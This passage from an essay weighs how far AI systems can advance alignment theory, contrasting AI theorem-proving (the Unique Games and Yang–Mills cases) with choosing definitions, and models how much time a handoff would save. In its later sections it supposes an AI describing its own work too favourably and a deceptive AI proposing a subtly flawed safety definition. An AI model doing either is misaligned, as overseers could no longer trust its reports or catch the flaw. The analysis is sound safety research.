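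The other half of the prize problem is to prove the mass gap, meaning that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten sees no comparable groundwork for this half and guesses that a solution is far off. If he is right, the AI finished the half for which a person had left a plan, as Nesov would expect. But similar guesses have been inaccurate. A week before Alpöge's announcement, Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050.

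### Proving a theorem and choosing what to prove

AI did not choose any of these questions. The Unique Games Conjecture, which an OpenAI model proved in October 2026, shows how much the choice can matter. Subhash Khot proposed it in 2002. It concerns systems of equations of the form

xᵢ − xⱼ = b (mod p)

where "mod p" means that only the remainder after dividing by p counts. Suppose that some set of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations. Khot conjectured that, for large enough p, even finding values that satisfy 1 per cent is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none.

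Long before anyone could prove Khot's conjecture, researchers had shown that a proof would settle how closely fast methods can approximate the best answers to many practical problems. OpenAI's model invented a new mathematical code to prove the conjecture, which is creative work, but Khot had posed the question 24 years earlier.

Another difference between proving and formulating is that a program can check a formal proof but can't check whether a definition of "aligned" or "safe" captures what people care about. People can prove any number of correct theorems about a poor definition. The good regulator theorem of 1970 has a sound proof, but its conclusion also holds for a controller that uses no information. Someone with a machine that proves theorems on request could produce thousands of results like that in a week.

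Finding a good definition can be most of the work of developing a theory. Ten desirable properties of logical inductors follow from the single condition that defines them, but even a perfect theorem-prover could not have proved those results until somebody thought of the condition.

Debate theorists are still arguing about their definitions. In most of their theory, the AI's advantage over the judge is computing power. For example, the AI can find values that make a huge logical formula true, and the judge only has to substitute them and check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that they haven't. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a problem that is intractable in general, probably because it has learned what kinds of protein nature produces.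 The paper therefore proposes putting learning at the centre of the theory. If that is right, eight years of correct theorems have left out the judge's main difficulty, and no proof checker could have detected the omission.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI systems have in some cases proposed a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with very little human help. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says an earlier AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis mostly combined ideas that people had already toyed with. His first impression is that the full proof does something quite different.

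The best attempt to measure AI systems' ability to do theory is *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), which examined proofs from 38 of the 372 groups of problems covered by OpenAI's 6 October release. Xie found many new constructions, inequalities and ways of organising a proof. Some were useful beyond their original purpose. For example, Xie used a lemma from a proof about circuits three layers deep to prove a result about circuits of any fixed depth. Many other proofs applied an established method in a new setting. Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of the largest ones in modern algebra and geometry.

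This is weak evidence that AI cannot create such theories. Xie relied on AI to read the proofs, and chose the groups because their problems were famous. OpenAI had also asked its model to solve stated problems, so the answers were unlikely to include new fields of mathematics.

### Has AI proved anything about alignment?

None of the AI proofs that made headlines in 2026 proves a theorem about alignment, a field that has given AI little to prove. Aaronson, who teaches a university course on alignment theory, says the field has no textbook and no core of substantial theorems that researchers agree on.

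Mathematicians had thousands of exact open problems ready. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 of them, mostly with a single prompt, and it solved 372 groups, or about 9 per cent. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that each solution took about three hours of computing on average. Whole communities had spent years on many of these problems, while alignment researchers have spent far less time on theirs. A model might therefore solve a larger share of alignment questions, if researchers could write down a hundred of them exactly enough for Lean to check the answers. They already have long lists of open problems, but most are requests for a good definition.

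### Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

An AI that chose its own definitions would need research judgement, which researchers have begun to measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare pairs of research proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements with strong reported confidence, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with the final choice 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time.

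Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model's margin above chance was a little over a third of the human margin. Even that margin is uncertain, because 60 per cent of 92 is about 55 pairs, and someone tossing a coin would get at least that many right about 4 per cent of the time. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős three months earlier, so AI seems to have acquired skill at mathematics sooner than this kind of judgement.

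The human standard of 77 per cent is also flawed, because it measures how often researchers agree with one another, and they could agree on a wrong answer. One reader of the forum version of *TASTE* thought that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The proposals were for experiments, so the results are little evidence of how well either can judge theory.

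Anthropic has tested something closer to theory. Its 2026 index of conceptual reasoning includes 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many of them about an agent that meets copies of itself or accurate predictions of its own behaviour (Anthropic, 2026). Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on the subject, wrote most of them. Anthropic leaves out of the index another 130 questions, which ask which approach to decision theory a model favours. These questions most resemble choosing a definition, and experts have no agreed answers to them.

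AI will probably do better on alignment problems that come with a score. An agent trying to stop a model from flattering users can change the training, see whether the measured flattery falls, and try again hundreds of times.

Work on definitions has no such score. Baig and colleagues note that automating safety research will require skill at hard-to-verify tasks, such as coming up with research ideas. An AI might also describe its own work too favourably. That would matter for a handoff, because a theorist who gets a new definition from an AI will probably also get the AI's explanation of why it is a good one.

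### How much time could a handoff save?

AI is now far better at proving than at formulating, so a handoff would speed up some parts of a project much more than others. Suppose a project takes people T years, a share f of that time goes on proving things, and AI makes the proving s times faster. The project now takes

T × (1 − f + f/s)

Take the twenty-year project from the worked example, and suppose that AI proves things ten times as fast as people:

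| Share of the work that is proving | Years needed | Chance of finishing before AGI on Metaculus dates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10% |
| 60% | 9.2 | 28% |
| 90% | 3.8 | 50% |

Speeding up proofs soon stops helping, because the rest of the work still takes time. If proving is 60 per cent of the work and AI does it instantly, the project still takes eight years, and the chance of finishing rises only from 28 to 33 per cent. Nobody has measured how much of the work in alignment theory is proving, but Aaronson's description of the field suggests that the share is currently low. It should rise as theorists settle on definitions, since they can then hand the theorems to AI.

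These figures assume that people do all the formulating. If AI learned to do that well too, it could finish much more of the theory, but people would lose the protection that made the Riemann proof safe to accept. Lean would still reject a deceptive AI's false proofs, but the AI could propose a definition of safety with a gap that nobody notices.

Nesov's claim is about what unfinished human work adds to a handoff, and that depends on how much better AI does with it than without it. Take the twenty-year project on neural networks, which has a 90 per cent chance of being incomplete when AGI arrives. Suppose AI would then finish it in time to be useful in 40 per cent of cases if it had the researchers' agenda, and in 25 per cent if it started from nothing. With the worked example's other numbers, the agenda adds

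0.9 × (0.40 − 0.25) × 0.5 × 100 ≈ 7

That is slightly more than the 5 that the project gains from the chance that people finish it themselves. The agenda would add nothing if AI did equally well without it or failed either way. The Yang–Mills proof is some evidence that AI does better with an agenda than alone, but the 15-point difference used here is an assumption.

A research agenda is most useful to an AI that is good at proofs if it contains exact definitions and conjectures and a record of which definitions failed and why. One reader of Nesov's post thought that researchers who expect to hand the work to AI should above all develop ways to verify an approach and find out early whether it can work. People can do that without finishing the theory.

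They will also need time to read what the AI produces. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, at first found OpenAI's proof so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. She and several other leading experts, including Khot, took about three weeks to understand it well enough to explain it to colleagues, even though they already knew exactly what it proved. Researchers who received a new theory of alignment from an AI would also have to work out whether it was about the right thing, and they might have only weeks to do it.
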